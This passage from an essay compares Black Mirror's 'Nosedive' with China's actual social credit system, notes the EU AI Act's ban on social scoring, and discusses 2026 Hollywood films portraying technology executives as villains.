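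Specialists on China have spent years correcting this. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who translates Chinese laws, argued in 2017 that foreign coverage reflected Western fears of technology more than the Chinese documents. Vincent Brussee, then at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, called the social credit system "quite boring" in the title of a 2021 article. They describe a patchwork of government records and blacklists with no single national score, much of it used to track whether companies obey regulations.

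| | "Nosedive" | Chinese social credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Everyone, after every meeting | Courts, regulators and some local governments |
| What they judge | Charm and manners | Mostly unpaid court debts and breaches of regulations |
| Form | One score for each person | Many separate records and blacklists; points in some trial cities |
| Penalty | Worse housing, travel and company | For court debtors, a ban on buying air and high-speed rail tickets, among other things |

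The myth of a Chinese "Nosedive" had some basis in fact. Some cities, such as Rongcheng, tried giving residents points, and a private company affiliated with the shopping firm Alibaba offered its customers a score called Sesame Credit. The blacklists can also be harsh, and people listed by mistake may struggle to get off them. But the comparison drew attention to the wrong part of the Chinese state. The police platform in Xinjiang recommends people for detention without any public score or ratings from neighbours.

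European lawmakers also took up the idea of a social score. The EU's AI Act bans AI that rates people on their social behaviour or character if the rating causes them to be treated badly without justification or in an unrelated setting. Nobody has shown that the episode or the reporting produced this rule. It is useful either way, because a European agency or company could build such a system even if China has not.

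### Technology executives as villains

In 2026 the film industry turned from invented companies to real ones. Waxman's *Hollywood declares war against tech oligarchs* counts at least six hostile films and series within a few months. They include *The Social Reckoning*, about a whistleblower at Facebook, Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk*, and *Artificial*, a drama about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, due in December. Joe Street, a historian who wrote a book on Silicon Valley in film, told Marketplace (*Hollywood brings Big Tech's drama to the big screen*, 2026) that films about such people were young and quirky in the 2010s and have since become dark.

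In The Straits Times' *Hollywood's fresh take on Big Tech titans*, J. M. Tyree, who edits the journal *Film Quarterly*, attributed the change to the public's fear of power held by a few individuals. Waxman thinks the film industry has its own grievance, because streaming companies have upset its finances and its studios are being bought with technology money. Both explanations could be true. But films take years to make, so producers chose most of these subjects before they could know the public mood in 2026.

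Only some of the six films concern AI. *The Social Reckoning* comes closest to the older stories because it deals with algorithms that amplified hate speech because angry users stayed longer, which benefited Facebook. These films also avoid the hidden cabals that mislead viewers of other stories, since everyone knows who runs Facebook. Their weakness is that biographies blame individuals. A viewer who comes away disliking Mark Zuckerberg may want a nicer person in his job, which would leave the job as powerful as before.

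Technology companies have more say over these stories than the NSA had over *Enemy of the State*. In 1998 the NSA could only show Scott's team round the building and hope the film would portray it well, whereas a technology company that owns a studio can turn down the script, probably without the public ever hearing about it. Waxman points out that Netflix, Amazon and Apple are now among the most important producers in Hollywood, and that David Ellison, who runs Paramount with the backing of his father, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, is buying Warner Bros. Netflix did make *The Altruists*, a series about the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, but a convicted fraudster from another industry is a safe target.
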